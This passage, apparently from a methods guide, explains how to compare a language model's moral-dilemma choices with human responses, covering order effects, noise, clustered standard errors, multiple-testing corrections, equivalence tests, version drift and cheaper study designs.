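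In dilemmas A, B and C, most people reject the greater-good course and the model usually chooses it. Suppose this is true in all four combinations of order and direction and in all five paraphrases, with the model choosing that course at least 58% of the time and people at most 44%. In the regression, v would be about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0 for these dilemmas and near 0 for the rest.

The other checks should agree before anyone calls this a difference in values. Noise can push a mixed population's share below 50% even when most of its members slightly favor the greater good. That explanation becomes unlikely if only 36% of people rate the greater-good course higher on dilemma A, compared with 78% of the model's runs. If the model also refused 4% of the questions about dilemma A, its share had it answered them all would be between 72% and 76%, still a clear majority.

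The original 25 points then divide as follows:

| Source | Points |
|---|---|
| Answer order | 10 |
| Direction of the question | 5 |
| The 17 dilemmas that fit the noise factor | 3.9 |
| Dilemmas A, B and C | 6.1 |

Only the 6.1 points from dilemmas A, B and C might reflect a difference in values, and even this number depends on the comparison. If the model had people's leanings and half their noise on all 20 dilemmas, it would have averaged 62%, so by that comparison the three dilemmas raise its share by about 8 points. Reporting the shares on each dilemma is more informative, because averages can mislead, as they did in the transitivity study by Wasson and colleagues.

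If A, B and C all involve breaking a promise, the researchers might suspect that the model gives promises less weight than people do. Because they noticed this pattern after seeing the answers, they should test it by writing new dilemmas about promises and collecting new answers from both the model and people.

### Why more runs don't replace more dilemmas

The balanced gap of 10 points is an average over 20 dilemmas. The gaps on individual dilemmas have a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the standard error of the average is 16.7/√20 = 3.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. Treating all 40,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of only 0.5 points. Miller warns against this because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent.

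The smaller error would be about right for a claim about only these 20 dilemmas. But researchers usually want to say something about dilemmas of this kind in general, and for that the dilemmas are the sample. Adapting Miller's formula to a gap between two groups gives

standard error = √[(V + W/K)/n].

n is the number of dilemmas, and K is the number of answers each group gives per dilemma. V is how much the true gap varies between dilemmas, and W is the random variation in a single pair of answers. In the example, with gaps in percentage points, V is about 277 and W is about 3,050.

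| Dilemmas | Answers per dilemma in each group | Total answers in each group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.7 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 2.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same 20 dilemmas barely makes the average more precise. Using 40 dilemmas instead improves precision more, even with a tenth as many answers.

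With few dilemmas, the usual confidence intervals also tend to be too narrow. In a simulation based on Huang's 18 dilemmas, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average. Using t intervals, which allow for small samples, raised this to about 93%. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters (here, dilemmas) as the usual minimum for one common type of standard error.

### Many tests and claims of no difference

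Testing 20 dilemmas separately gives 20 chances of a false alarm. If the model differed from people only in noise, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Holm method corrects for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Suppose dilemmas A, B and C have p-values below 0.0001 for their departure from the noise prediction, and the next smallest is 0.02. The first three pass, but the fourth fails because 0.02 is above 0.05/17, which is about 0.003.

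Huang estimated 276 biases, and 139 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14. After a Holm correction and a minimum size of 0.05, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias. The biases therefore clearly exist, but the stricter test makes it less certain that every configuration has one.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a difference is too small to matter, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference. They first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Suppose the margin for the effect of answer order on people is 5 points, and the estimated effect is 1 point, as in the example. With a standard error of 1.2 points, the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 3.1. This is entirely within the margin, so the researchers can say that order has no important effect on people's average.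 With a standard error of 4 points, the interval would run from −5.9 to 7.9, and the test would be inconclusive.

Saying that the noise factor fits 17 dilemmas is also a claim of no difference, in this case between the observed and predicted shares. For a dilemma that divides people evenly, 1,000 answers per group give a standard error of about 3.5 points on that difference, so the 90% interval extends almost 6 points either way. The study could therefore show that the shares on such a dilemma match to within 10 points, but not to within 5.

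### When the model changes during the study

A hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. For example, the order effect in Sonnet 4.6 halved. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June 2026 and before none in August, and during the same period it began refusing the two vet dilemmas. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang cites, the weights and configuration behind a model's name stay fixed, but the systems that deliver it to users can change.

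Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing all the forms in random order throughout the study. Huang collected the forms one after another, and so could not check most configurations for changes during collection.

Researchers should also record the date, settings and amount of reasoning for every answer, and repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study. They should then compare how often the model chose each option, because comparing individual answers can mislead. When Huang repeated identical prompts weeks apart, 98.8% of Sonnet 4.5's answers matched, but only 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's did. Yet Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model with a fixed 92% chance of picking one of two answers would match itself only about 85% of the time.

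### What each control leaves open

| Rival explanation | Telltale sign | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position or label | The choice changes when the options swap places | Both orders for both groups | The full size of the preference, because the pull moves shares towards 50% |
| Yes/no phrasing | Opposite questions get the same answer | Both directions, plus ratings | A pull that is stronger in one direction |
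| Wording | The gap varies between paraphrases | Several checked paraphrases for both groups | Features that all the paraphrases share |
| Choice noise | One factor converts people's log-odds into the model's | Separate noise scales and repeated questions | Whether the model has less noise or stronger preferences |
| Misreading | Wrong answers about who dies | Comprehension questions and items with a clearly better option | Errors that occur only in harder dilemmas |
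| Refusals | Refusals cluster on certain dilemmas | A separate record, with upper and lower limits | What the model would have chosen |
| Familiarity | The gap differs between published and new dilemmas | New dilemmas for both groups | How closely the new dilemmas resemble old ones |
| Translation | Two translations into one language get different answers | Translation checks and bilingual respondents | Differences in moral force that reviewers miss |
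| A different test | Answers to related items fit together differently in the two groups | A test of measurement invariance, or claims only about choices | Whether a choice reflects a broader trait |
| Version drift | Repeated prompts give different shares | Forms in mixed order and repeated prompts | What caused the change |
| Chance | A few significant results among many tests | The Holm method and new dilemmas | Differences too small for the study to detect |

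### A cheaper version

A smaller study can still estimate the average gap. Researchers could give 200 people ten dilemmas each from a set of 40, randomly assigning one of two paraphrases, one of two answer orders and one of two question directions. The model would receive the same 200 questionnaires. This gives 50 answers per dilemma from people and 50 from the model. If the gaps vary as they do in the example, the standard error of the average gap would be 2.9 points.

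The smaller study gives much less precise results for single dilemmas. With 50 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and each combination of order and direction gets only 12 or 13 answers. Researchers therefore couldn't show that the two groups' majorities stay opposed in every form. They could pick the dilemmas with the largest gaps and collect 1,000 new answers for each from both groups. The second analysis should exclude the first 50 answers, because chance variation in them partly determined which dilemmas the researchers picked.
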